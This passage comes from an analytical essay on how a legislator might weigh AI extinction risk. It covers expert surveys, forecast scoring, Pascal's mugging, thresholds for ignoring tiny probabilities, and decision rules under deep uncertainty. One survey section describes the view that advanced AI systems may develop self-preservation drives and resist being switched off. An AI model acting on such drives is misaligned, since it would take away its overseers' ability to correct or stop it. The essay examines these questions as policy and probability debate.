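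Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high, because people who believe AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting it. They say that in parts of the AI safety community, a high p(doom) has become a sign of commitment. There are also pressures in the other direction. Gowers admits that he long resisted thinking about extinction from AI because he feared having to face moral responsibilities he would rather avoid. He wonders whether, if he came to believe in a 30% risk within five years, he could look his young grandson in the face without making a big effort to reduce it. Surveys of people who have thought hard about extinction will miss researchers who have avoided the subject for similar reasons, and nobody knows how many there are.

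### Why the experts disagree

Surveys reach more people than the tournament did but give them less time to think. Tokson relies on a survey that he says found a majority of AI experts put the probability of extinction or its equivalent at 10% or higher. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field 2025) reports that in the largest such survey, by AI Impacts, roughly 40% of respondents gave catastrophic outcomes a chance of more than 10%. If Tokson and Field mean the same survey, the difference may come from people who answered exactly 10%, or from the wording of two separate questions. The difference is awkward for Tokson because his argument refers several times to what a "majority" of experts believe.

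In his own survey, Field asked about the reasons for disagreement instead of the probability. He emailed 1,090 people and got 111 responses, mostly from academics who work on machine learning. Their answers fell into two clusters. Some respondents see AI as a tool that people can control and switch off, while others expect advanced systems to become agents with their own drives, including self-preservation. The second group was more familiar with AI safety research. Overall, 63% of respondents had at most heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would pursue some of the same subgoals, such as staying switched on.

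Seventy-seven percent of the respondents agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that these risks are generally overstated. A campaigner could quote the first figure and a critic the second. At least a fifth of the respondents must have agreed with both statements. The two views are consistent, because someone can think that colleagues should worry about a 1% risk and that people who say 30% are exaggerating.

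Field suggests that some skepticism comes from not knowing the research, but his data offer only modest support. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking the risks overstated was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in that opinion. The correlation may also arise because people who already worry about AI are more likely to read about its dangers. Field tested his suggestion more directly by randomly assigning respondents to read one of four short texts. Their opinions barely changed, though one short text is little exposure to the research. His comparison of professions is even weaker evidence. The average scores he reports for safety researchers are all multiples of one-seventh, which suggests that there were only seven of them. Most came from a fellowship program that Field belonged to.

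### Scoring the forecasters

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that when forecasters can't justify their estimates of very rare events, their track records can't show whom to believe either. In their thought experiment, two forecasters answer many questions whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0% and 100%. One always gives the true probability. The other does the same but never goes below 1%, so she answers 1% even when the truth is one in a million. Narayanan and Kapoor say each would have to make on the order of a hundred million forecasts under the logarithmic score, or a trillion under the Brier score, before the perfect forecaster had a 95% chance of the better score.

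The logarithmic score is the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Call the cautious forecaster's minimum ε, here 0.01. It affects only the questions whose true probability is below ε, which make up a fraction ε of the total. On those questions it costs her an average of ε/4 under the logarithmic score and ε²/3 under the Brier score. Spread over all the questions, the losses come to

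ε²/4 = 0.000025 (logarithmic) and ε³/3 ≈ 0.0000003 (Brier)

Luck has a far larger effect. Whether an event happens typically moves a forecaster's score on that question by 0.5 under the logarithmic rule and 0.2 under the Brier rule. The effect of luck on an average shrinks only with the square root of the number of questions, so detecting a difference half as large takes four times as many questions. The number needed therefore grows in proportion to 1/ε⁴ for the logarithmic score and 1/ε⁶ for the Brier score, which gives the hundred million and the trillion. A calculation that keeps the constants gives about two billion and two trillion.

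These numbers are so large mainly because the two forecasters answer different questions, so one may get luckier events. If both answered the same questions, their scores would be identical on 99% of them and most of the luck would cancel out. About 100,000 questions would then be enough under either rule. If every question concerned an event with a true probability below 1%, about a thousand would be enough.

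A large overestimate is even easier to detect. If a forecaster gives a 1% chance to each of 300 unrelated events, her estimates imply that about three will happen, with only a 5% chance that none will. If the true chance of each is one in a million, almost certainly none will happen. Narayanan and Kapoor go too far when they call such overestimation "simply empirically undetectable". Detecting it in estimates of 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 events, which is harder but conceivable for things like equipment failures.

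But a forecaster's record on equipment failures wouldn't help the legislator much in judging forecasts about AI. She would need a record on hundreds of rare events, unrelated to one another but similar enough to extinction from AI that skill at forecasting them would carry over, and there are no such events. So the lack of a reference class also keeps her from using a track record to judge the estimates, and a better scoring rule would not fix that.

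Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that scoring rules raise estimates. Under the logarithmic score, a forecaster who gives 0% to an event that then happens receives an infinite penalty. They conclude that an unsure forecaster should choose the higher end of her range, though they state more exactly in a footnote that she does best by reporting the average of the range. The forecaster torn between four figures from 0.01% to 10% should therefore say 2.8%, which is higher than three of the four. A cost-benefit analysis should use the same figure, so the scoring rule isn't biasing her answer.

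### A good record on a different question

Forecasters do have a record on AI's capabilities, and most have underestimated recent progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated it most, AI experts underestimated it less, and the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. In March 2025, Todd himself published figures for what AI would be able to do by the end of 2026, and they also turned out to be too low.

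Forecasters did better in a narrower exercise. *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, by the research group Epoch AI, found that the median forecast for the end-of-2025 score on FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, was 40%, and the actual score was 40.7%. Forecasts were too low by 12.6 points on a test of simple computer use and by 20 points on Cybench, a test of hacking skills. Forecasters were good at extending a trend on a familiar test by one year, but the longer forecasts that Todd reviewed left more room for error.

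Todd's results weaken one argument for the low tournament figure. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that if anyone's extinction estimates deserve trust, the superforecasters' do, because experts in a field tend to predict worse than trained forecasters. Experts have since predicted AI progress better than the superforecasters have. But extinction risk also depends on whether people can control the systems, whether uncontrolled systems would do harm, and how governments respond, and someone who predicts AI progress well could still judge all of these badly.

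The tournament asked about extinction by 2100, so the date when forecasters expect human-level AI also matters. If a superforecaster expected it in 2045 and now expects it in 2030, her 0.38% estimate might rise because there are 15 more years of exposure, or because society will have less time to prepare. A forecaster who had thought AI would probably not reach that level this century ought to raise her estimate a lot, but one who thought people would keep control of AI whenever it came needn't change hers much.

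Narayanan and Kapoor favor forecasts of capabilities and economic effects, because the outcomes are known soon enough to show who predicts them well. They warn that the wording of forecasting questions can mislead. In 2024, forecasters on the site Metaculus gave a 96% chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" by 2040. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the number, but only because the question defined parity as performance on graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science. In their view, passing those exams wouldn't show that an AI system could replace a single worker.

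### What the state owes the people it restricts

Narayanan and Kapoor object to governments acting on guesses about extinction risk, but not to companies or private donors doing so, because governments can force people to comply. A legislator who takes away a freedom owes the public an explanation, and she can't give one if her forecaster has none to offer. They hold that a liberal state shouldn't restrict freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs "that reasonable people can reject". Their example is a ban on the open release of AI models. Small companies and researchers who depend on open models would be hurt most, and they could fairly ask why somebody else's guess about extinction should decide the matter. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore place the burden of proof on those who want the restriction.

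Tokson replies that this principle, taken seriously, would invalidate a "massive swath" of existing law. He is right if it means that one reasonable objector can veto a restriction, since reasonable people disagree about speed limits and drug approvals. It is easier to accept a milder version, that the more a law restricts people, the better the explanation for it has to be. Narayanan and Kapoor seem to accept something like this, since they say that forecasts need less justification when the policy prepares for economic disruption. On the milder version, a guess might be enough for a law that makes companies publish their safety tests, but the licence would need more than that.

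The burden of proof also explains why they examine only reasons the estimates might be too high. They acknowledge reasons the estimates might be too low, but find them less persuasive and set them aside because people use the high figures to argue for restrictions. That may be a fair rule for a debate, but it isn't evidence that the risk is low. And their prediction that restrictions would increase the risk is open to the same doubts as the forecaster's 5%.

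Narayanan and Kapoor ask the reader to imagine that they predict, without evidence, an 80% chance of aliens landing within ten years. Nobody should take that prediction seriously. But suppose astronomers had detected an alien fleet due to arrive in twenty years. A government would still have no reference class for alien visits and no theory of what the visitors wanted, but it would be foolish to wait for either, because the sighting itself would be reason to prepare. Whether AI is more like the unsupported prediction or the approaching fleet depends on what researchers observe in AI systems, and a survey of people's p(doom) estimates is a poor substitute for those observations.

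### What the numbers are good for

Defenders of forecasting, among them a product manager at Metaculus, reply that people who avoid numbers still make predictions, but vaguer ones. When Narayanan and Kapoor call a risk "negligible", a reader can't tell whether they mean one in a thousand or one in a billion. Numbers also make contradictions easier to notice. Suppose a critic puts the risk of extinction at one in a million. He also thinks there is a 1% chance that an AI-assisted cyberattack will shut down the US power grid for a day, and that such an attack would raise his estimate to one in a thousand. Multiplying the last two figures gives a risk of 1 in 100,000 from that scenario alone, which is ten times his stated total. He has to change one of the three figures, but he might not have noticed the problem if he had only called the risk "remote".

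Forecasts can also show how opinion changes as evidence arrives. In mid-December 2021, Metaculus users gave a 34% chance that Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023. The figure was 45% by late January and reached 70% on February 11, and Russia invaded on February 24. A government that followed the forecast would have had useful warning. But the forecasters were responding to troop movements and diplomacy, and the question was settled within weeks. The equivalent for AI would be for forecasters to agree in advance which events should raise or lower everyone's estimate, and then watch for them.

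Even so, a single p(doom) is hard to interpret. Lina Khan, when she chaired the US Federal Trade Commission, described herself as a techno-optimist because hers was only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor would use that label only for someone whose estimate was about a thousand times lower. They conclude that everyone might as well skip the numbers, because experts express vague fears as precise-looking figures that policymakers then translate back into vague fears.

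In October 2026, after agreeing to advise a new institute for mathematical work on AI safety, Gowers publicly set out his thinking without arguing for a position. He sorts the arguments into layers: the objections that first occur to people, the usual answers to them, the replies to those answers, and so on. His main argument in January 2025 was that an AI would need to have wants before it could want to kill everyone. He now places his old arguments in the first layer and asks readers who dismiss the danger for such reasons to find out the standard answers. The 2023 talk *Will AI end everything?* reaches a numerical estimate, but the speaker describes the talk as mostly a guide to thinking about the question. Listeners said it made them feel able to work the problem out for themselves instead of deferring to others.

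Public reasoning of this kind meets Narayanan and Kapoor's demand for an explanation better than a survey average does. A citizen who will lose something under the licence can read an argument and say which step is wrong, but she can only believe or disbelieve "3%". The legislator would still need a forecast, though, because arguments about whether AI could want to kill people don't show how much risk the licence would remove.

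The forecast needed here is conditional: it estimates how the probability of extinction would change if the licence became law. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander 2026) reports that specialized AI systems now equal or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary questions, such as who will win an election. Researchers don't yet know how well that skill carries over to conditional questions, such as how the election result would affect the chance of a stock market crash. Conditional forecasts are harder to score because only one of the two scenarios happens, so if the licence passes and nothing goes wrong, nobody can check what would have happened without it.

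## The argument that any nonzero chance of catastrophe is enough

The lawyer who told the legislator "You cannot rule it out" made no forecast, so the weaknesses of forecasting don't count against him. But he still needs some claim about how much weight a possibility deserves. In the stronger version of the nonzero-chance argument, any probability will do:

1. The probability that AI causes human extinction is greater than zero.
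2. The licence would lower that probability.
3. Any reduction in the probability of extinction, however small, is worth the cost of the licence.
4. The government should therefore require the licence.

The weaker version replaces "greater than zero" with a modest figure:

1. On a credible view of the evidence, the probability that AI causes human extinction is at least 1%.
2. The licence would remove a meaningful share of that risk.
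3. Removing that share is worth the cost of the licence.
4. The government should therefore require the licence.

"You cannot rule it out" supports only the opening premise of the stronger version.

### When any probability would do

The cost-benefit rule contradicts the claim that any reduction in risk is worth the cost. As long as the policy costs something and the loss is finite, some reductions are too small to justify the cost. For the $100 billion licence, the break-even reduction was 1 in 48,000, counting only American lives. To justify the licence on that basis, a supporter would have to show that it reduces the risk by at least that much, not just by more than zero.

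The stronger version works only if the loss is so large that the break-even point is almost zero. *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* (Bentham's Bulldog, 2025), a pseudonymous blogger's defense of work on existential risk, considers a future with 10^52 happy people. At the official value of a life, $100 billion is equivalent to about 7,000 lives, so the licence would break even if it lowered the risk by about 1 in 10^48. That is roughly the chance of tossing 160 heads in a row, and few people could honestly claim to doubt the licence that much.

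But the same multiplication applies to the chance that the licence causes extinction, perhaps by letting a more reckless developer take the lead. The legislator still has to estimate which of two tiny probabilities is larger. Infinite stakes make the problem worse. Bentham's Bulldog also suggests that if there is any chance of creating infinitely many happy minds, the expected number is infinite. Passing the licence and rejecting it would then both have infinite expected value, because either choice might lead to that future, so the calculation can't favor one over the other.

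### Chappell and the 1% model

In *Rule High Stakes In, Not Out* (2025), the philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell gives the reasoning behind the weaker version. He argues that someone who is 99% confident in a low-stakes model shouldn't feel reassured, because the other 1% can account for nearly all of the expected loss. He builds on a point by Toby Ord and colleagues about calculations of tiny risks. If a physicist puts the danger of an experiment at one in a billion, but one in a thousand such calculations contains a serious mistake, the chance of a mistake matters more than the calculated risk.

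Suppose the legislator is 99% sure that the licence would do nothing, and gives a 1% chance to the view that it would lower the risk of extinction by one percentage point. Her expected reduction is 1 in 10,000, which comes entirely from the view she thinks unlikely and is nearly five times what the licence needs to break even. But if she gave that view a 0.1% chance, the expected reduction would be 1 in 100,000 and the licence would not break even. The weaker version therefore depends on an ordinary probability estimate that someone has to defend.

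Chappell was criticizing an argument by another philosopher, David Thorstad, about longtermism, the view that improving the far future is one of the most important things people can do. Thorstad had argued that the case for reducing existential risk depends heavily on the "time of perils" hypothesis that the risk is high now but will soon fall and stay low. If humanity faced a 20% risk of extinction every century, it would last about five centuries on average, so preventing one disaster would gain little. If the risk fell to 1 in 10,000 per century, humanity would last 10,000 centuries on average.

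Thorstad called the hypothesis probably false and the arguments for it inconclusive. Chappell replied that this doesn't show the expected stakes are low. With the figures above, someone who gives the hypothesis a 1% chance should put humanity's expected future at about 105 centuries, 100 of which come from that 1% chance.

### Thorstad's reply

In *The nontrivial probability gambit*, Thorstad (2025) objects that Chappell and Bentham's Bulldog answered criticism of a strong claim by giving the claim a modest probability, without offering substantial new evidence for it. He compares this to Pascal's Wager, which says you should believe in God because even a small chance of an infinite reward outweighs any earthly sacrifice. The many-gods objection is that some other god might punish believers forever, so the same reasoning also supports disbelief.

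Thorstad gives the example of a "time of carols", in which everyone in the future is tied up and forced to listen to Christmas carols without end. The story is wildly implausible, which is reason enough to dismiss it without thinking up an equally wonderful future to balance it. Thorstad says he would probably be comfortable giving the carols story a probability below 1 in 10^100.

He thinks that most strong claims about the distant future start out with tiny probabilities, because they compete with one another and their probabilities can't add up to more than 100%. The time of perils hypothesis, in the form that produces the largest values, also combines four claims: that existential risk is 10–20% this century, that it will fall within a few centuries, that it will fall by a factor of at least 10,000, and that it will then stay low for about a million years. If each claim had a 30% chance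 given the ones before it, the chance that all four are true would be 0.8%. At 3% each, it would be less than one in a million.

The move also weakens with repetition, since each appeal to a 1% chance divides the expected benefit by a hundred. If extinction were certain without the licence and impossible with it, the licence would return $48,000 for every dollar it cost. Now suppose its supporters ask the legislator to grant only a 1% chance that companies build superintelligence soon, a 1% chance that it would then kill everyone, and a 1% chance that the licence would prevent this. The licence still returns almost $5 per dollar after two of these concessions, but only 5 cents after all three. With 10^52 lives at stake, supporters could repeat the move more than 20 times before the expected benefit fell below the cost, but Thorstad would ask why anyone should accept the figure of 10^52.

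Chappell replied in the comments under Thorstad's post that he had been explaining how expected value works, and that his numbers were illustrations for readers with starting beliefs like his own. He had already made an exception for cases where an opposite scenario cancels out the high stakes, but he doesn't consider the time of carols remotely as credible as the time of perils.

Chappell is right about the logic, since people sensibly insure against a house fire even though one is also improbable in any given year. But he wrote in his original post that the time of perils hypothesis "can (and should)" shape our judgments. By writing "should", he assumes that the hypothesis deserves more than a negligible probability, and Thorstad can fairly ask why.

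A reader of *Rule high stakes in, not out* argued that nobody can avoid extreme confidence, because anyone who thinks humanity might last for millions of years must believe that extinction in some distant century is almost impossible. The reader later retracted this argument. If the risk in the Nth century is 1 in N, no single estimate looks overconfident, yet humanity's expected lifespan is infinite. The example also shows that an average can be a poor guide to what is likely. If those risks began in the second century from now, humanity would have only a 50% chance of surviving that century and a 1% chance of lasting through the hundredth.

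### Who has to argue for the starting figure

A prior is the probability that a person gives a claim before considering the specific evidence. Thorstad thinks that anyone who gives a strong and implausible claim more than a negligible prior should give an extensive argument for doing so. Chappell objects that people disagree about which claims are implausible, and he says the person who should argue is whoever wants to change the other's mind. His rule suits a conversation that can end in disagreement, but the legislator has to vote, and a vote against the licence also depends on an estimate.

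She can make some progress by asking how specific each claim is. "AI kills everyone with an engineered virus in 2031" is one of countless possible stories, so its probability should start very low. "People lose control of AI that surpasses them" covers many stories, so the low probability of each one doesn't make the claim improbable. "The licence would prevent this" is narrower, because it also requires the danger to arise after release, from a company the law covers, in a form that an examiner could detect.

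In *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research*, Chappell argues that a reasonable person should give at least a 1% chance to superintelligence arriving within five years, and that nobody can be confident humanity would survive it for long. He concludes that the risk warrants urgent research and precautions. One commenter replied that the chance in any given decade is far less than 1%, because language models can't identify the skills they lack and efficiently learn them. Another started from a 25% chance over the next hundred years, or 2.5% for an average decade, and cut that fivefold to be careful. The commenter thought the remaining 0.5% was still worth worrying about. The progress described in Todd's review makes a figure far below 1% hard to defend today.

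Chappell's 1% is the chance that superintelligence arrives, so if it then had a one-in-ten chance of killing everyone, the risk of extinction would be 0.1%. He also leaves open what form the precautions should take, so a legislator could accept all his premises and still vote against the licence.

### Pascal's mugging

Critics often say that acting on such small chances is giving in to Pascal's mugging. *Pascal's mugging*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, credits the original story to Yudkowsky. In it, a stranger threatens to kill an astronomical number of people unless you give him five dollars. However strongly you doubt him, he can raise the number of victims until the expected loss outweighs the five dollars.

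*How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger* (Hiller and Hasan, 2023) retells a later version of the story by Bostrom. An unarmed mugger asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to return the next day with more money. Pascal thinks the mugger has a 1-in-1,000 chance of keeping his promise, so the mugger offers 2,000 times what the wallet contains. The expected payment is then twice what Pascal would hand over.

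The mugger succeeds because he learns Pascal's probability before naming the prize. Pascal can prevent this by assigning lower probabilities to larger claims, for example a 1-in-10^n chance that anyone has power over 10^n lives. The mugger then gains nothing by raising the number of victims. Hiller and Hasan propose a "many muggers" defense, modeled on the many-gods objection. For all Pascal knows, somebody else might reward him just as much for keeping his wallet, and if the two possibilities are symmetrical, he can ignore the offer.

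A legislator who knows only that the licence might prevent extinction, and might also cause it, is in much the same position as Pascal. She would have a reason to favor one side if researchers showed, for example, that pre-release tests reliably catch dangerous behavior. Evidence that the danger is large would not be enough. According to *AI safety can be a Pascal's mugging even if p(doom) is high* (Thornley, 2026), a case is a mugging when there is only a tiny chance that paying makes a difference.

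### Ignoring small probabilities

Some philosophers respond to the mugger by treating very small probabilities as zero. *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (Monton 2019) recommends this however large the payoff. Proposed thresholds vary widely. Thorstad reports that the eighteenth-century mathematician Condorcet set the threshold at about 1 in 100,000 and the mathematician Émile Borel set it at 1 in a million. Monton's threshold is 5 × 10^-16, or 1 in 2 quadrillion, which is 20 billion times lower than Condorcet's.

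Wherever the line is drawn, the same danger can fall on either side of it, depending on the length of time considered. An existential risk of 1 in 100 per century is about 1 in 5.2 billion per minute. By Borel's standard, a government should act on that risk when it considers the whole century but ignore it when it considers each minute separately. Monton's line is low enough to avoid this problem with minutes, but not with microseconds. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, argues that every rule for ignoring improbable outcomes depends in this way on how people divide up the possibilities.

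Lundgren and Stefánsson (2020), in *Against the De Minimis Principle*, argue that such rules either ignore risks that nobody should ignore, including a person's certain death, or are unusable for ordinary people with limited information. If a factory's fumes are certain to kill exactly one of the ten million people who live nearby, each resident's risk is 1 in 10 million, which is below Borel's line even though one of them is certain to die.

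Having no threshold below which probabilities are ignored is uncomfortable too. In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas imagine someone who has a guaranteed prize and is offered a series of trades. Each trade multiplies the prize enormously but lowers the chance of winning it by 1% of its current value. Each looks like a good trade, but after 1,400 of them the chance of winning is below one in a million. Anyone who accepted every trade has to say that this tiny chance is better than the guaranteed prize, which Beckstead and Thomas call reckless. To avoid that conclusion, a person must either refuse a trade at some point, however large the new prize, or deny that a series of improvements makes the final option better than the first.

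This dispute doesn't affect the $100 billion licence. The licence's break-even point is a risk reduction of 1 in 48,000, which is above even Condorcet's threshold, so any reduction too small for Condorcet to count would also be too small to justify the cost. The dispute matters more for cheaper policies. A $1 billion research program would break even at about 1 in 4.8 million, but a legislator who followed Condorcet or Borel would reject it even if it reduced the risk by several times that much.

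### One in a million

Gregory Lewis, who works on existential risk, argues against calling a risk Pascalian if its probability is above one in a million, because people sensibly guard against risks this small all the time. A jet engine fails about once in 400,000 flight hours, and engine failure causes a fatal crash less than once in a million flights. Pilots still train for engine failure in simulators and plan their response before each takeoff. A pilot who skipped the plan would almost certainly land safely, but people admire careful pilots and don't think those pilots have been fooled. Lewis allows that a probability like 1 in 10^60 may need different treatment.

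He argues that people should multiply the probability of a risk by the stakes before they dismiss it. He doesn't claim that every precaution against a one-in-a-million risk is worth buying, since a lower probability makes a project proportionally less valuable. Lowering the risk of extinction by one in a million would save 340 American lives in expectation, worth about $4.8 billion. That would justify a $1 billion research program but not a $100 billion licence.

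His examples have an advantage over AI because airlines know from long experience how often engines fail. Chappell suggested in reply to Lewis that even extremely small probabilities can guide action when good data or well-understood mechanisms support them. He proposed that Pascalian probabilities are more or less made up and could be wrong by many orders of magnitude. By that standard, a well-measured probability of 1 in 10 million could justify an aviation rule, while an invented figure of 1 in 100,000 could be too unreliable to justify the licence.

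### How low an estimate can reasonably go

People who hold the 1% view may regard any much lower figure as overconfident. Brian Chau's *On the Reasonableness of Low Probabilities in Scaled Systems* disputes this. Besides his coin tosses, he cites a result about random networks. It concerns whether a driver could visit each of a million towns exactly once and return home, if the roads connect randomly chosen pairs of towns. With an average of 13 roads per town, such a trip is almost certainly impossible, because about 30 towns will have fewer than two roads. With an average of 22, the chance that one exists is above 99%. Only a narrow range of averages gives a probability that isn't close to 0 or 1.

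Chau draws his real-world evidence from economic history. Past scientific and industrial revolutions began with a burst of innovation and then slowed, and he says all of them reached diminishing returns long before producing anything like superintelligence. The AI researcher Neel Nanda argued that however large a system is, a person's reasoning about it is a small system that can easily go wrong. Chau replies that evidence can justify great confidence until someone finds contrary evidence or a definite flaw in the method, and he says the critics have offered neither.

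In the road example, someone who knows that the average is 13 can say that the trip is practically impossible, but someone who is only 95% sure, and thinks the average might otherwise be 22, should put the chance of a trip at about 5%. An extreme estimate is reasonable if the forecaster knows which side of the threshold the world is on. Chau's history gives some reason to expect AI progress to slow, but earlier revolutions didn't automate research itself, so that history is weak support for a probability like one in a trillion.

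One of Chau's readers, who puts the risk at a low percentage, said they got that figure by adding up the probabilities of several scenarios, including a system trained toward the wrong goal and a person who deliberately builds a destructive one. The reader then wondered whether they had good reasons for each probability or were just reluctant ever to write down zero. Anyone who gives the legislator a figure of 1% should be able to say which is true of their own estimate.

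### From "we cannot know" to "it will be fine"

The opposite mistake is to argue that because nobody has any idea what will happen, everything will be fine. Alexander (2023) named this the safe uncertainty fallacy in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, a reply to the economist Tyler Cowen. In *There Is No Turning Back on AI*, Cowen (2023) had recommended "radical agnosticism" about AI and called extinction a distant possibility, like every other specific future.

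Alexander's counterexample is an approaching alien starship, which nobody would find comforting just because its purpose was unknown. He then considers several arguments Cowen might have in mind, one of which is that no invention has ever wiped out humanity. Like the figure for mammal species, this argument depends on the choice of reference class. Alexander could instead count the times a more intelligent species replaced its predecessor, which would put the base rate near 100%.

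Another possible argument, that extinction has about a 1% chance because it is only one of a hundred possible outcomes, is weak because the outcomes needn't be equally likely and a person who wanted a smaller figure could make the list longer. Alexander's own rule, that someone who knows nothing about a statement should give it a 50% chance, has a similar weakness. Someone who knows nothing about a bag of marbles would give "the next one is red" 50% and could do the same for blue and green, which adds up to 150%.

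Alexander also rejects the idea that a risk should be treated as zero until someone proves otherwise. He recalls that early in the Covid-19 pandemic, doctors told people to relax because there was no evidence that the virus spread between humans, even though nobody had studied the question yet.

Cowen's essay contains a stronger argument, in a passage that Alexander doesn't quote. Cowen imagines someone asking whether he would board a plane without knowing if it could land. He answers that staying on the ground isn't an option, because the long period of American dominance and slow technological change is ending anyway. If nobody can foresee what AI will do, the effects of a law that delays it are also unknown, including whether it makes extinction more likely. Cowen would rather go ahead and get the benefits he expects, which are cheaper intelligence, help with other existential risks and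 a longer American lead over China. He also supports research on making AI do what people intend, and has funded some of it.

He also warns against trusting pessimism that comes from long reflection. People who keep thinking about the future may grow gloomier whatever the facts are, because destruction is easy to describe and the many ways a society adapts and holds together are hard to picture. This is a fair warning about vivid stories of doom, but it doesn't show that they are false.

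Cowen's agnosticism also conflicts with his optimism, because he predicts that the good from AI will considerably outweigh the bad while saying that no one can predict this kind of change. His comparisons with fire and the printing press are also limited, because people can look back only on technologies that humanity survived. Although change may be unavoidable, its speed and terms are not fixed. His argument is strongest against a proposal to halt AI development. A licence would let development continue under conditions, so the legislator could agree with Cowen that the old stability is over and still vote for a licence.

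In the May 2023 EconTalk interview *Tyler Cowen on the Risks and Impact of Artificial Intelligence*, Cowen argued that people worried about AI need a more convincing case and are too willing to give the state power over a risk that is far from certain. He also challenged them to produce a mathematical model of the danger, according to *Tyler Cowen's challenge to develop an actual mathematical model*, a forum post about the interview. Economists such as Gan have since built such models.

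## Ways to decide when no probability can be trusted

The legislator may conclude that the forecaster's 5% is a guess and that the lawyer who says "you cannot rule it out" hasn't said how large the risk is, but she still has to vote. Decision theorists have worked out rules for choosing without probabilities, and some supporters of AI regulation rely on them. The rules don't require a forecast, but they do require other things that may be just as hard to get, such as a complete list of what could go wrong under each option.

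### Does deep uncertainty exist?

Under deep uncertainty, people can name the possible outcomes but can't defend any probabilities for them. The economist Frank Knight distinguished this situation from measurable risk in 1921, and John Maynard Keynes later gave the examples of the prospect of a European war and the price of copper twenty years ahead. RAND's *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty* defines the term more broadly, to include cases where the parties can't agree on the probabilities, on how the system works or on how to value the outcomes. Extinction from AI fits this broader definition because forecasters disagree on its probability, even if one of them happens to be right.

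*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) cites the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's view that regulators will always face some Knightian uncertainty. Sunstein sees no basis for saying whether the chance that AI does horrific harm within fifty years is 10%, 20%, 40% or 60%. He grants that total ignorance is rare. More often, a regulator can place a risk within a range, such as 1% to 5%, but can't say where in that range it lies.

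Phillips-Robins (2022), in *Catastrophic risk, uncertainty, and agency analysis*, calls deep uncertainty "an incoherent concept in practical policymaking". He follows the economist Milton Friedman, who held that we can treat people as if they assigned a probability to every event. New Yorkers may say nobody can know the chance of a terrorist attack on the subway tomorrow, but those who take the train to work must think the chance is negligible. A person at a crosswalk must choose either to cross or to wait. In the same way, a vote against the licence is a bet that it would do more harm than good.

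Phillips-Robins also uses a Dutch book argument. Someone who pays 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if AI causes a catastrophe, and another 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it doesn't, will lose 20 cents whatever happens, because exactly one ticket will pay out. She can avoid this loss by keeping track of her probabilities and making sure they add up to 100%.

Sunstein replies that he could infer probabilities from the way his two Labradors react to cars and strangers, but that wouldn't mean the dogs never face uncertainty. Choices are also a poor guide to what people believe. A legislator who votes for the licence might put the danger at 15% or at 90%, or she might not think in probabilities and want only to avoid the worst outcome. Phillips-Robins is right that she can't avoid betting, but she still doesn't know the odds, so she needs to find out how much her vote depends on them.

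### One table, three rules

The table below gives invented losses for restricting AI and for letting development proceed. Restricting AI leads to some loss even if AI is dangerous, because the restrictions are a burden and don't prevent all the harm.

| | AI is dangerous | AI is benign | Worst cost | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restrict | 20 | 10 | 20 | 10 |
| Proceed | 100 | 0 | 100 | 80 |

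In *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), the economists Dominitz and Manski define three rules she could apply here. Under maximin, which the statistician Abraham Wald studied in 1950, she would choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The worst outcome is a loss of 20 under restriction and 100 otherwise, so she would choose restriction.

Leonard Savage thought that rule too pessimistic and suggested another in 1951, now called minimax regret. Regret is the difference between an option's loss and the smallest loss available in the same circumstances. The rule is to choose the option whose largest possible regret is smallest. Proceeding has a regret of 80 if AI is dangerous, and restricting has a regret of 10 if AI is benign, so the choice is again restriction.

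The third rule, expected value, needs a probability. If p is the chance that AI is dangerous, restriction has an expected loss of 10 + 10p and proceeding has an expected loss of 100p. Proceeding has the lower expected loss whenever p is below 1 in 9, or about 11%. At the forecaster's 5%, this rule would favor proceeding, while the other two rules favor restriction.

Maximin and minimax regret can also favor different choices. If restriction led to a loss of 99 in both cases, maximin would still favor it, because proceeding could lead to a loss of 100. Minimax regret would favor proceeding, because it could be only 1 worse than restriction, while restriction could be 99 worse than proceeding. *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (2025), a paper on climate economics, finds maximin often too conservative and minimax regret less so.

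Minimax regret can still involve implicit probabilities. With two options and two possible states of the world, it gives the same answer as assuming each state has a 50% chance. A legislator who thinks AI is much more likely to be benign than dangerous may not want a rule that treats the two as equally likely.

Decision theory doesn't rank any of the three rules above the others, according to Dominitz and Manski. Its only firm requirement is to discard any option that is sometimes worse than another and never better, and neither option in the table can be discarded on that basis. The legislator may still be able to decide if she can defend a range of probabilities instead of a single figure. If her range is 15% to 60%, restriction has the lower expected cost throughout, because the whole range is above the 1-in-9 break-even. If it is 1% to 5%, proceeding has the lower expected cost. If her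 range includes the break-even, she needs a better estimate or another rule.

The table also assumes that restriction can't cause a catastrophe. Suppose there is a third possibility, in which AI would be safe if today's leading companies built it, but restriction would give the lead to a reckless developer. Restricting would then bring a loss of 100, and proceeding would bring none. Both options now have a worst loss of 100, so they tie under maximin. Minimax regret now favors proceeding, because restriction's largest regret rises to 100. On expected value, restriction is better only if the chance that AI is dangerous exceeds the chance of this backfire by more than 11 percentage points.

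Adding one column changed the answer under one rule and left another rule with no answer. Dominitz and Manski warn that the chosen action "can vary markedly" with the states the decision maker lists. She claims knowledge she doesn't have if she lists too few, and ignores credible information if she lists everything imaginable.

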